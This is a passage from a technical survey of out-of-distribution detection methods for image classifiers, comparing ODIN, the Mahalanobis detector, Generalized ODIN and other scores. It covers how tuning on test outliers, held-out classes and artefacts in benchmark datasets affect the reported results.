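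Stoica and colleagues also tested PRO, but only on images that an attacker had altered. One attack lowers the scores of ID images so that the detector flags them, and the other raises the scores of outliers so that it accepts them. Both target the underlying score, not PRO itself. Against the weakest attacks on CIFAR-10, which change each pixel value by at most two grey levels, PRO raised GEN's AUROC from 72.0% to 81.8% for the first attack and from 56.9% to 73.0% for the second. On CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC from 49.9% to 50.3% and from 47.0% to 51.5%. PRO thus helped against both attacks in these CIFAR-10 tests, although Stoica and colleagues argue that a method that pushes in one direction is vulnerable to attacks from the other.

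Kalita and Singh tried six mild image changes, including a two-degree rotation, slight blur and faint noise. Their score combines how often the predicted class stays the same with how little the top probability changes. On 14 CIFAR-10 networks, it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 84.1%, against 89.0% for MSP, and CIFAR-100 images with 84.4%, against 85.3%. Using only the noise raised the AUROC for house numbers to 91.0%, above MSP, but left CIFAR-100 at 84.6%. These tests used these scores in place of MSP, so they don't show what the scores would add to it.

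Other researchers have moved the perturbation inside the network. *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) perturbs internal features instead of pixels. Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, perturb the features of medical images along directions that correspond to recognizable concepts. Like PRO, their method assumes that outliers react more. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a negative near-OOD result for a detector that switches off random parts of a network and measures how its internal representation shifts. *VMF-GOS* (2026) still uses ODIN's direction, raising the probability of the predicted class before computing an energy score.

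### Fewer pixels, or a much larger step

Two variants keep ODIN's formula but change how much of the image they perturb, or how strongly. *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024) used binary classifiers to compare i-ODIN, which barely changes the image, with full perturbation.

These classifiers have only two classes, so there is one gap between logits and the temperature can't change the ranking. Any difference between ODIN and MSP therefore comes from the perturbation. One classifier separates waterbirds from landbirds, and the outliers are pictures of land or water with no bird. Full perturbation, which raises the classifier's confidence, improved AUROC from 77.2% to 84.9%, while i-ODIN stayed at 77.2%. The other classifier separates grey hair from other hair colours in portraits, and the outliers are bald men. There, full perturbation lowered AUROC from 82.5% to 71.2%.

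ODIN's FPR95 was 100% in both, even where its AUROC improved. This may be because the perturbation pushed many scores to exactly 1, the maximum. If more than 5% of the outliers score 1, the detector can't catch 95% of them without flagging every image.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021) instead chose the temperature and step size that made MSP perform worst with a skin-disease classifier, which lowered MSP's AUROC to 50%. The resulting step size, ε = 0.2, is a thousand times the value that tuning had given ODIN for unknown diseases. They then ignored the softmax and examined the network's internal activations using subset scanning. This method calculates how unusual each unit's activation in a layer is compared with its activations for familiar images, then searches for the group of units that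 is most unusual as a whole.

For photographs from other equipment, mostly phones and ordinary digital cameras, this method reached an AUROC of 91.0%, compared with 74.4% for MSP. In the network's first layer, adding the perturbation before scanning raised the AUROC from 41.6% to 85.4%. For two skin diseases left out of the training data, the same method did worse than chance, at 47.6% and 40.4%, while MSP reached 80.9% and 73.2%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added noise blurs the features that distinguish one disease from another.

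## What happens to the gains when detectors are not tuned on the test outliers?

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN separately for each outlier set. Because the best perturbation depends on the outliers, this tuning may have improved ODIN's results. The Mahalanobis detector, introduced later in 2018 with even larger reported gains, relied on the same kind of tuning and had more settings. MSP, the baseline for both, has no settings to tune, so it could not benefit from access to the outliers.

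The test used different images from those used for tuning, so neither detector could benefit from memorizing particular images. The advantage came from tuning on the same kind of outlier that appeared in the test. Settings that work on 1,000 photographs of house numbers will probably work on the next 9,000, but they may not work on textures or unknown animals.

### Tuning on one outlier set and testing on another

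Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on each of their seven outlier sets in turn and tested every version on all seven. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, six of the seven tuning sets, including both sets of random noise, gave identical results. Tuning on the seventh, cropped LSUN, turned the perturbation off, but ODIN still performed far better than MSP.

The tuning set mattered a little more on WRN-28-10. ODIN's FPR95, averaged over the five photographic sets, was 21.9% when the tuning and test images came from the same set, 25.2% after tuning on Gaussian noise and 27.3% after tuning on cropped LSUN. MSP's was 39.0%. Tuning on outliers from the same set as the test images therefore accounted for at most 5.3 of the 17.1 points that ODIN gained over MSP.

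This is good evidence that tuning on the test outliers did not create ODIN's gains on these two. But both networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the photographic outliers were all objects or scenes, with no house numbers or textures. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the best ε on these sets ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038, so a poor choice of tuning set could have hurt detection more there. Liang and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on that network.

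Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, turned the idea into a general protocol that uses three datasets per experiment. They train the classifier on the first, the ID data. They then choose the detector's settings and threshold to separate the ID data from a second dataset, and measure how accurately the detector separates the ID data from a third dataset not used for training or tuning. Half of the test images are outliers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

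They ran each detector on 308 combinations of datasets, drawn from handwritten digits, clothing, letters, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, STL-10 (which has larger photographs), and random noise. The classifiers were a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50. For ODIN, they searched the same range of settings as Liang and colleagues.

The comparison included an ordinary binary classifier, trained to distinguish the ID images from those in the second dataset, to show how misleading a two-dataset test can be. The classifier was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its accuracy on the third averaged only 68%. In general, the detectors with the most freedom to fit the tuning outliers looked best in the two-dataset test and lost the most in the three-dataset test.

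ODIN, with only two settings and a threshold, did better. It was the most accurate detector on the larger and more varied images, ahead of methods that average several networks or model the density of the images. But its average accuracy on these images was below 80%, and Shafaei and colleagues concluded that none of the detectors was ready for them.

These accuracies are not comparable with AUROC because they depend on the threshold as well as the ranking. A threshold that separates photographs from noise may accept far too many unfamiliar photographs. Setting the threshold on ID images alone avoids part of this problem. MSP also had to take its threshold from the tuning outliers, so ODIN had no special access to the test data in this protocol, and it still did better. The experiments did not include ODIN without its perturbation, so they don't show which of its two additions was responsible.

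### How the Mahalanobis detector works

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that ignores the softmax and looks at the network's features, the numbers that it computes in its inner layers. They run the training images through the network and record the average features μ_c of each class c. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which describes how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. The score of an image with features f(x) is

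M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

This is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features, with variances of 4 and 0.25, and the nearest class average is zero for both. An image with features (2, 0) has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1, while one with features (0, 2) has a squared distance of 2²/0.25 = 16. Both are the same ordinary distance from the average, but the second deviates in a feature that usually varies much less, which is stronger evidence that the image is out of distribution.

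Lee and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. The class probabilities then take exactly the form of a softmax. Other distributions can also lead to a softmax, so the argument makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

The full detector has two further parts. One is a perturbation like ODIN's, which moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises M. The other combines several layers. The detector computes a separate score M_ℓ for each chosen layer ℓ, with its own perturbation, and adds the scores up with weights α_ℓ:

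final score = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ

Lee and colleagues set the weights by training logistic regression, a simple classifier, to separate 1,000 ID images from 1,000 outliers from the same dataset as the test outliers. The detector therefore contains a small supervised model of the difference between the ID data and the kind of outlier it is tested on. Shafaei and colleagues' binary classifier took the same approach much further.

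Lee and colleagues report the share of outliers rejected instead of FPR95, so higher is better. The table shows what each part of their method contributed on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers (SVHN) as the outliers.

| Detector | Outliers rejected (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.5 | 89.9 |
| ODIN | 86.6 | 96.7 |
| Mahalanobis, final layer only | 54.5 | 93.9 |
| Mahalanobis, final layer, with perturbation | 92.3 | 98.3 |
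| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.5 | 98.4 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers, with perturbation | 96.4 | 99.1 |

The perturbation raised the share of outliers rejected by 37.8 points when the detector used a single layer, compared with the roughly three points it added to ODIN's temperature-scaled score on CIFAR-10 networks. It added only 4.9 points when the detector combined several layers, so perturbing the input and combining layers apparently fix many of the same errors. The 37.8- and 4.9-point gains come from one network and one outlier set, and Lee and colleagues had tuned the detectors on house numbers.

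### Tuning on adversarial images instead

Lee and colleagues also tuned both detectors without real outliers, using adversarial images made from the in-distribution data instead. The networks and test images stayed the same, so any change in the results is due to the tuning.

The table gives the percentage of outliers rejected. For ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, the first number comes from tuning on the test outliers' own dataset and the second from tuning on adversarial images. Results for TinyImageNet and LSUN are averaged.

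| Network and training data | Outliers | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 40.2 | 86.2 → 70.5 | 90.8 → 89.6 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, LSUN | 62.8 | 94.3 → 90.0 | 96.1 → 96.1 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 26.7 | 70.6 → 39.8 | 82.5 → 62.2 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, LSUN | 17.2 | 41.9 → 42.7 | 89.0 → 89.3 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 32.5 | 86.6 → 40.3 | 96.4 → 75.8 |
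| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, LSUN | 45.1 | 73.2 → 69.8 | 98.0 → 96.8 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 20.3 | 62.7 → 12.2 | 91.9 → 41.9 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, LSUN | 19.6 | 47.4 → 32.6 | 90.9 → 63.5 |

ODIN kept most of its advantage on TinyImageNet and LSUN, where its average lead over MSP fell from 28.0 to 22.6 points. This agrees with Liang and colleagues' finding that the tuning set hardly matters for such outliers. On house numbers, the lead fell from 46.6 to 10.8 points, and ODIN did worse than MSP on the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. The original ODIN experiments did not include house numbers, so they could not have shown this.

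House numbers are also the outliers on which ODIN's perturbation hurt detection most in the OpenOOD results. Tuning on house numbers can reduce the perturbation or turn it off, while tuning only on adversarial images gives no reason to do so. This may explain the large losses, although the perturbation's effect could differ on these networks.

The Mahalanobis detector also lost the most on house numbers, where its lead over MSP fell from 60.5 to 37.5 points. On the other outliers, its lead fell from 57.4 to 50.3 points. It kept a larger part of its gain than ODIN did, despite having more settings. Lee and colleagues point out that the Mahalanobis detector did better with adversarial tuning than ODIN did with real outliers. This is true for 15 of their 18 combinations of network and outliers (the 18 include two networks trained on house numbers). The three exceptions all have house numbers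 as the outliers.

On the DenseNet trained on house numbers, adversarial tuning gave ODIN the same results as MSP on all three outlier sets. Tuning probably selected T = 1 and ε = 0, which make ODIN identical to MSP.

Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) point out in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* that using adversarial images still requires choosing how strongly to alter them, and that Lee and colleagues do not discuss how to choose.

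The Mahalanobis detector's lead also did not carry over to a larger dataset. In the ImageNet tests of *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, its mean AUROC was 62.0%, compared with 79.3% for MSP. The paper suggests that having a thousand classes makes the Gaussian model less workable, so tuning may not be the cause.

### Generalized ODIN

*Generalized ODIN* makes two changes so that the method needs no outliers at all. The first concerns ε. The procedure tries six values, from 0.0025 to 0.08, and keeps the one that gives the highest total score on ID validation images:

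ε* = argmax_ε Σ_x S(x̃)

where x̃ is the image x after a perturbation of size ε. The argument is that a step that raises ID scores a lot should leave outliers behind. But the procedure never checks how much the outliers' scores rise. In ODIN's first-order formula, every increase in ε raises the score, so a maximum exists only because the network is not linear. The search in effect looks for the largest step that still raises the scores of ID images. It also has no zero among its candidates, so it can't turn the perturbation off.

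The second change is to the classifier. An ordinary classifier computes the probability of each class on the assumption that the image is in-distribution. By the rule of conditional probability,

p(class | in-distribution, image) = p(class and in-distribution | image) / p(in-distribution | image)

The paper uses this quotient to explain overconfidence. If an outlier has a 10% chance of being in-distribution and a 9% chance of being an in-distribution member of some class, dividing the second probability by the first gives 90% confidence in that class. Either probability alone would have been low enough to identify the outlier.

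*Generalized ODIN* therefore builds each logit as a quotient, fᵢ = hᵢ / g. The network computes the divisor g, a number between 0 and 1, from the image's features, so g acts as a temperature that varies from image to image. The dividend hᵢ measures how well the image fits class i. In the paper's preferred version, hᵢ is the cosine of the angle between the image's features and a weight vector for that class. Training uses the ordinary loss on fᵢ, but the detector discards g and uses the largest hᵢ as its score. The paper acknowledges that nothing in the loss forces h and g to behave like the two probabilities.

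This second change requires training a new classifier, so the detector is no longer post-hoc. It also lowered a ResNet-34's test accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.5% to 75.8%.

To see what tuning contributed to the older methods, the paper compares their published results with those of versions set up without outliers. Its untuned ODIN uses T = 1000 and the ε found on ID images, and its untuned Mahalanobis detector adds the layers' scores with equal weights. The tuned figures come from Lee and colleagues, who trained their own networks with the same design. The table gives the percentage of outliers rejected and includes MSP for both sets of networks.

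| Training data | Outliers | Lee's networks: MSP / tuned ODIN / tuned Mahalanobis | Hsu's networks: MSP / untuned ODIN / untuned Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 58.9 / 92.4 / 95.0 | 47.4 / 51.9 / 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 66.6 / 96.2 / 97.2 | 56.3 / 59.2 / 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 40.2 / 86.2 / 90.8 | 40.5 / 48.7 / 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 17.6 / 42.6 / 86.6 | 22.3 / 59.4 / 82.0 |
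| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 16.7 / 41.2 / 91.4 | 23.7 / 64.0 / 82.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 26.7 / 70.6 / 82.5 | 18.9 / 35.3 / 43.3 |

(Hsu is the first author of *Generalized ODIN*.)

Giving up tuning on the test outliers may not explain all of ODIN's fall on CIFAR-10, from 92.4% to 51.9% on TinyImageNet and from 86.2% to 48.7% on house numbers, because the networks changed too. MSP has nothing to tune, yet its rejection rate for TinyImageNet images was 11.5 percentage points lower on the second set of networks. The results also vary widely between training runs. The 51.9% is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points.

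Even allowing for this, untuned ODIN did badly on CIFAR-10. Its lead over MSP on the same networks was only 2.9 to 8.2 points, compared with 29.6 to 46.0 for the tuned version. The step size, ε, is a likely cause. On Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 DenseNet, a temperature of 1000 with no perturbation rejected 85.1% of the resized TinyImageNet images. The untuned version used the same temperature and rejected far fewer, which suggests that the search on ID images produced a harmful ε, although the difference between the networks may also have contributed.

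The results were worse still for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. Untuned ODIN's AUROC was below MSP's on all six photographic outlier sets, and on house numbers it was 63.9%, compared with 87.7% for MSP.

On CIFAR-100, ODIN seems to improve when it is not tuned on the test outliers, rejecting 59.4% of TinyImageNet images instead of 42.6%. Removing that information should not improve a detector, so the networks matter here too. Liang and colleagues' own DenseNet rejected 55.7% of these images with tuned settings, much closer to the untuned figure than to the 42.6% from Lee and colleagues. The gains over MSP are almost equal, at 37.9 points for Liang and colleagues' tuned version and 37.1 for the untuned one. On house numbers, however, the share rejected fell from 70.6% to 35.3% without tuning.

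The Mahalanobis detector's results hardly dropped on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its result on house numbers fell from 82.5% to 43.3%. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern with adversarial images on the same design.

### How much of Generalized ODIN's gain is perturbation?

The complete *Generalized ODIN*, with its new classifier and its perturbation, rejected more outliers than tuned ODIN in all six rows of the table, and more than the tuned Mahalanobis detector in five. A detector can therefore do very well without seeing outliers. The paper gives results for the ResNet-34 with and without perturbation, which show where the gain comes from. The table gives the mean AUROC in percent over six photographic outlier sets (two versions of TinyImageNet, two of LSUN, iSUN, and house numbers).

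| Training data | MSP, ordinary classifier | New classifier, no perturbation | New classifier with perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8 | 97.3 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.6 | 92.5 | 95.0 |

Retraining the network with the new last layer gained 7.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 15.9 on CIFAR-100. The perturbation then added 2.5 points on CIFAR-100 but lost 0.2 on CIFAR-10. On house numbers, it lowered AUROC with both classifiers, by 0.8 and 0.4 points.

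These numbers also qualify the paper's claim that perturbation with an ε chosen on ID images improves or maintains every score. The supporting chart uses a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, where perturbation did help.

### Scores with nothing left to tune

If the perturbation adds so little, a detector could leave it out and have no settings to tune. Techapanurak and colleagues proposed such a detector some months before *Generalized ODIN*, and the two have almost the same last layer. Techapanurak's detector multiplies the cosine for each class by a scale s before the softmax. The network computes s from the image's features, so s corresponds to 1/g in *Generalized ODIN*. The detection score is the largest cosine before scaling, which takes only one forward pass to compute.

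This detector also requires retraining, which lowered a WRN-28-10's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 81.0% to 78.5%. Anyone who can't accept that loss can keep the ordinary network for classification and use the retrained one only for detection, but this means running two networks.

Techapanurak and colleagues compared their cosine score with ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector in two tests. In the usual test, the two baselines were tuned on the test outliers, and the cosine score was at least comparable with them. In the second test, modelled on Shafaei and colleagues' protocol but measured in AUROC, the baselines were tuned on one outlier set and tested on the others, and the cosine score did much better. The cosine score has nothing to tune, so its own results are the same in both tests. They also noticed that the cropped TinyImageNet and LSUN images released with ODIN have a black frame two pixels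 wide, which could make them easier to detect, and they mainly used versions without it.

*Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the source of the earlier timings for input perturbation, also changes the training so that the detector needs neither input perturbation nor a validation set of outliers.

GradNorm achieves something similar without retraining. It measures how far the softmax probabilities are from an even split over the classes, computes the gradient of that quantity with respect to the network's weights, and sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries. On ImageNet, its mean FPR95 was 54.7%, compared with 77.0% for MSP and 71.0% for the energy score.

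But a score without settings can still benefit from the test outliers if results on them guided its design. GradNorm uses only the weights of the last layer. With the weights of all layers, its FPR95 would have been 69.4%, so about two thirds of its gain over MSP depends on that choice. The paper supports its choices of layer and norm with results on the same four outlier sets it uses for the main comparison. Similarly, *Generalized ODIN* highlights the cosine version because it was the most robust in the paper's own tests. This kind of selection is milder than tuning on each outlier set separately, since the same design is used for all of them, but MSP did not benefit from it.

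### Held-out classes in place of outliers

Many newer post-hoc detectors have settings, and their results also depend on the tuning data. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several of these detectors on different outlier sets and found that even the detectors' ranking could change. They propose a way to make outliers for tuning from the training data.

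1. Pick some classes at random and train a new copy of the network on the remaining ones. For the new copy, the held-out classes are unknown.
2. Repeat this with other random choices of classes, to get several networks with different held-out classes.
3. Search for the detector settings with the best average AUROC at separating known from held-out classes across all these networks.
4. Do this for several numbers of held-out classes, and keep the number whose settings do best on freshly drawn images.
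5. Use those settings with the original network, which knows all the classes.

Holding out too few classes makes the simulated outliers insufficiently varied, but holding out too many makes the new networks differ too much from the original. For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues held out one to five classes, repeating each number ten times, which meant training 50 extra networks. They trained 80 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet, and they name this extra training as the method's main limitation.

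The comparison covered five detectors. The nearest-neighbour detector has only one setting, the number of neighbours. The other four change the network's internal features and then compute an energy score. ReAct caps large feature values, and ASH removes small ones. VRA does both and also raises the values in between, which takes three settings. PLF reshapes the features with a more general function that has seven settings.

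For comparison, they also tuned the same detectors on Gaussian noise and on adversarial images, choosing the strength of each with the same kind of search. The table gives the mean AUROC in percent over the six outlier sets of the OpenOOD benchmark, first for CIFAR-10 and then for CIFAR-100. The last column shows the results of tuning on the benchmark's real validation outliers.

| Detector (settings) | Noise | Adversarial images | Held-out classes | Real outliers |
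|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (1) | 89.3 / 76.8 | 89.0 / 79.2 | 89.8 / 80.7 | 89.3 / 80.5 |
| ASH (1) | 77.9 / 79.1 | 81.0 / 79.2 | 79.8 / 79.0 | 77.4 / 79.8 |
| Nearest neighbour (1) | 92.0 / 81.5 | 92.0 / 81.5 | 92.0 / 81.6 | 92.2 / 81.7 |
| VRA (3) | 74.5 / 68.7 | 89.0 / 79.1 | 89.8 / 80.8 | 91.0 / 81.1 |
| PLF (7) | 86.0 / 67.6 | 87.6 / 80.1 | 89.3 / 80.9 | 91.7 / 80.7 |

Noise is a poor substitute for real outliers when tuning a detector with several settings. Tuning on noise lowered the scores of VRA and PLF by more than 12 points each on CIFAR-100. Nearly any setting can separate photographs from noise, so noise gives little information about which setting is best. Tuning on noise can also fail for a detector with only one setting. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 63.8% on iNaturalist after tuning on noise, against 86.4% with adversarial images and 86.0%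 with held-out classes.

For VRA and PLF, held-out classes worked better than adversarial images on both CIFAR benchmarks. The ImageNet results are less clear. Mondal and colleagues write that, with a ResNet-50, their method was the best of the three for PLF on all five outlier sets, but their table shows it ahead on three of the five.

Tuning on held-out classes instead of real validation outliers lowered AUROC only slightly on average. Across the four benchmarks and five detectors, near-OOD AUROC fell by an average of 0.1 points, although it improved in 12 of 20 cases, and far-OOD AUROC fell by an average of 0.9 points. The losses were concentrated on the two ImageNet benchmarks, where far-OOD AUROC fell for every detector, by up to 3.4 points. One would expect this if held-out classes, which come from the same collection of photographs as the in-distribution data, mainly help tune a detector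 for near-OOD data.

An average loss of one point can be as large as the gain a detector was supposed to bring. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the plain energy score, which has nothing to tune, had a mean AUROC of 90.0% on the same six CIFAR-10 outlier sets. VRA and PLF beat that by 1.0 and 1.7 points when tuned with real validation outliers, but fell 0.2 and 0.7 points short when tuned with held-out classes. On CIFAR-100, where the energy score had about 80.2%, they kept a small lead.

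Mondal and colleagues did not include ODIN, but Liang and colleagues tested it with 20 held-out CIFAR-100 classes. The best settings for the DenseNet on those classes were T = 1 and ε = 0.0002, which is close to plain MSP. For resized TinyImageNet, the best settings for the same network were T = 1000 and ε = 0.0022, which lowered FPR95 from 84.4% to 46.3%. ODIN tuned on the held-out classes would probably have missed most of that gain.

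*Generalized ODIN* also uses only ID data, but it keeps T at 1000 and tries no ε below 0.0025. Two reasonable ways of tuning without outliers can therefore lead to nearly opposite settings. Tuning on held-out classes tends to select a detector that hardly perturbs the image, which suits unknown classes that resemble the known ones. Searching for the highest ID score tends to give a large perturbation, regardless of the outliers.

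## How does the choice of test outliers change the result?

ODIN improved least on the 20 CIFAR-100 classes that Liang and colleagues held out. Tuning had also produced settings close to plain MSP for those classes. The table shows FPR95 in percent for the DenseNet trained on the other 80 classes, along with each outlier set's distance from the training images.

| Outliers | Distance (MMD) | MSP → ODIN |
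|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 0.43 | 67.1 → 20.9 |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.40 | 72.9 → 22.7 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.120 | 84.9 → 45.9 |
| iSUN | 0.116 | 86.1 → 50.2 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 0.095 | 84.4 → 46.3 |
| The 20 held-out classes | 0.057 | 84.1 → 81.1 |

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two collections of images pixel by pixel. A function k gives each pair of images a similarity between 0 and 1, and

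MMD² = average k within the first collection + average k within the second − 2 × average k between the two

If images resemble those in the other collection as much as those in their own, the result is zero.

MSP accepted about as many images from the held-out classes as from the three resized sets. ODIN lowered FPR95 by 36 to 39 points on the resized sets but by only 3 on the held-out classes. The held-out classes are just as unknown to the network, so unfamiliarity can't explain that difference. Unlike the resized sets, they come from the same collection as the training data. Liang and colleagues show one case in which the DenseNet's outputs for a familiar apple and an unfamiliar red pepper are very similar.

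The result is similar for a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, where ODIN lowers FPR95 only from 81.8% to 81.4%. But when Liang and colleagues swapped the two datasets, ODIN improved the result by 9.9 points, so it can sometimes help even when the two sets of photographs are alike.

### New classes or new styles

Outliers from another dataset usually differ from the training images in both class and appearance. *Generalized ODIN* separates these two differences using DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same 345 classes in several styles. The experiment used a ResNet-34 trained on photographs of 173 classes and tested it on the remaining classes and on other styles. It used the untuned version of ODIN. The table gives AUROC in percent, first for MSP and then for ODIN.

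| Style | Known classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | (training style) | 75.1 → 69.9 |
| Sketches | 75.5 → 80.7 | 81.8 → 85.7 |
| Infographics | 79.6 → 82.7 | 82.1 → 85.3 |
| Quick drawings | 78.8 → 96.4 | 80.5 → 96.9 |

ODIN did worse than MSP on photographs of new classes and better on every other set. Its AUROC on new classes rose by 27.0 points when quick drawings replaced photographs. Among the quick drawings, replacing known classes with new ones added only 0.5 points. ODIN therefore responded mostly to style in this test. MSP was less sensitive to style, and its AUROC changed by 5.4 and 1.7 points in the same two comparisons.

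This suggests that the perturbation may detect differences in texture, contrast and sharpness. The gradient norm that it adds to the score measures how strongly the network reacts to small changes in pixel values, and that reaction may depend on these properties. Photographs of a new class mostly share them with the training photographs.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the experiment changed the temperature and the perturbation together. The search for ε also did not include zero, so a harmful step could have caused the loss on photographs of new classes. The OpenOOD results only partly fit the explanation, because the perturbation hurt detection both on near-OOD sets and on house numbers, which look quite different from CIFAR photographs.

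The Mahalanobis detector's results varied even more on DomainNet. Its untuned version had an AUROC of 53.6% on photographs of new classes, barely above chance, and 99.8% on uniform noise.

### Artefacts in the shrunken images

Some of the outlier sets in the ODIN paper also differ from CIFAR for an accidental reason. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found that a faulty resizing procedure had left artificial noise in the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet images. To test how much this noise gives away, they built a detector that uses no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixel values, which gives the image's total variation (TV), and compares the result with the average for the training images:

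smoothness score = |TV(x) − average TV of the training images|

A row of pixels with values 100, 102 and 101 contributes 4 + 1 = 5 to the total variation, while a noisier row with values 100, 140 and 90 contributes 1,600 + 2,500 = 4,100. An image that is much rougher or much smoother than usual gets a high score, which here means it is a likely outlier.

With CIFAR-10 as the training data, this score had an AUROC of 95.7% on resized LSUN and 90.5% on resized TinyImageNet. ODIN reached 95.4% and 92.1% on the same two sets with WRN-28-10, and 87.0% and 81.6% with WRN-40-4. ODIN was clearly better only on the DenseNet, at 99.2% and 98.5%. A high AUROC on these sets is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar objects.

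Tack and colleagues made replacement sets with a correct resizing procedure. The table compares AUROC on the original and replacement sets for the smoothness score and two trained networks. One network is an ordinary classifier scored by MSP. The other is the labelled version of their method, CSI, which also trains the network to tell images apart from their rotated copies.

| Detector | LSUN | ImageNet subset |
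|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score | 95.7 → 44.1 | 90.5 → 52.8 |
| MSP, ordinary classifier | 90.7 → 87.5 | 88.3 → 87.4 |
| CSI | 96.3 → 92.1 | 96.2 → 92.4 |

The smoothness score fell to about chance or below, but MSP hardly changed, so MSP had not depended much on the noise. CSI fell more than MSP, which cut its lead on the ImageNet images from 7.9 to 5.0 points. Part of the change may come from the images themselves, because Tack and colleagues drew new ones instead of resizing the old ones again. They did not test ODIN, so we don't know how much its results would fall on the replacement sets.

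The cropped versions have a different flaw, the black frame that Techapanurak and colleagues noticed. Four of the five photographic outlier sets in the ODIN paper therefore contain artefacts unrelated to their classes. But not all easy outliers are faulty. The smoothness score also reached 85.9% on house numbers, close to the 88.6% that the ordinary classifier reached with MSP.

### Known objects among the outliers

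ImageNet outlier sets have the opposite problem. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common sets and found that many showed objects from ImageNet's own classes. Not counting unclear images, these made up 59.5% of Places, a subset of Places365, and 57.0% of Species, a collection of plants, animals and fungi.

Some of the overlap comes from the class lists. Places has a class for hayfields, and ImageNet has one for hay. Other images happen to contain a known object, such as an airplane in a photograph of the sky. Many of the "striped" pictures in Textures show zebras, which are an ImageNet class.

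When an image labelled as an outlier also contains an object from a training class, a detector that correctly accepts it is marked wrong, and a better network can be penalised more. In one photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, a vision transformer recognised the oranges in the background, so the detector accepted the image. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so the detector rejected the image and was marked correct.

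When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images with known objects from Species, FPR95 on a vision transformer fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis detector. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The contaminated sets had therefore understated the Mahalanobis detector's advantage over MSP by about seven points.

They also built a clean outlier set called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked every image themselves. To help remember the thousand ImageNet classes, they looked at a network's five most likely labels for each image. They left out any image that showed, or might have shown, an object from one of those classes.

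Even on clean data, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that results varied greatly between classes. Their best combination, the Mahalanobis detector on a vision transformer, wrongly accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often mistake for sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which they mistake for bagels. The maximum logit, which is close to ODIN without perturbation, improved on MSP mainly for the easier classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for every class as well as the mean.

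They added 17 sets of simple synthetic images that any good detector should reject. On a ConvNeXt network, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every completely black image, while MSP rejected them all. A camera fault could easily produce such an image.

### Audits from 2026

ImageNet itself also contains outliers. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) started with 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the thousand classes. Two annotators examined each image, and a third joined when they disagreed. The annotators found that 962 images did show a known class and could not decide on 980 others. The remaining 655 became a new outlier set. One shows a fish called a Denison barb, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

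They then ran 21 post-hoc detectors, not including ODIN, on EVA02-L, the most accurate of their ImageNet classifiers. The table gives, in percent, the lowest FPR95 any detector reached on each set and the share of the set's images in which Bitterwolf and colleagues had found known objects.

| Outliers | Images with known objects | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 5.8 |
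| Textures | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| Places | 59.5 | 25.3 |
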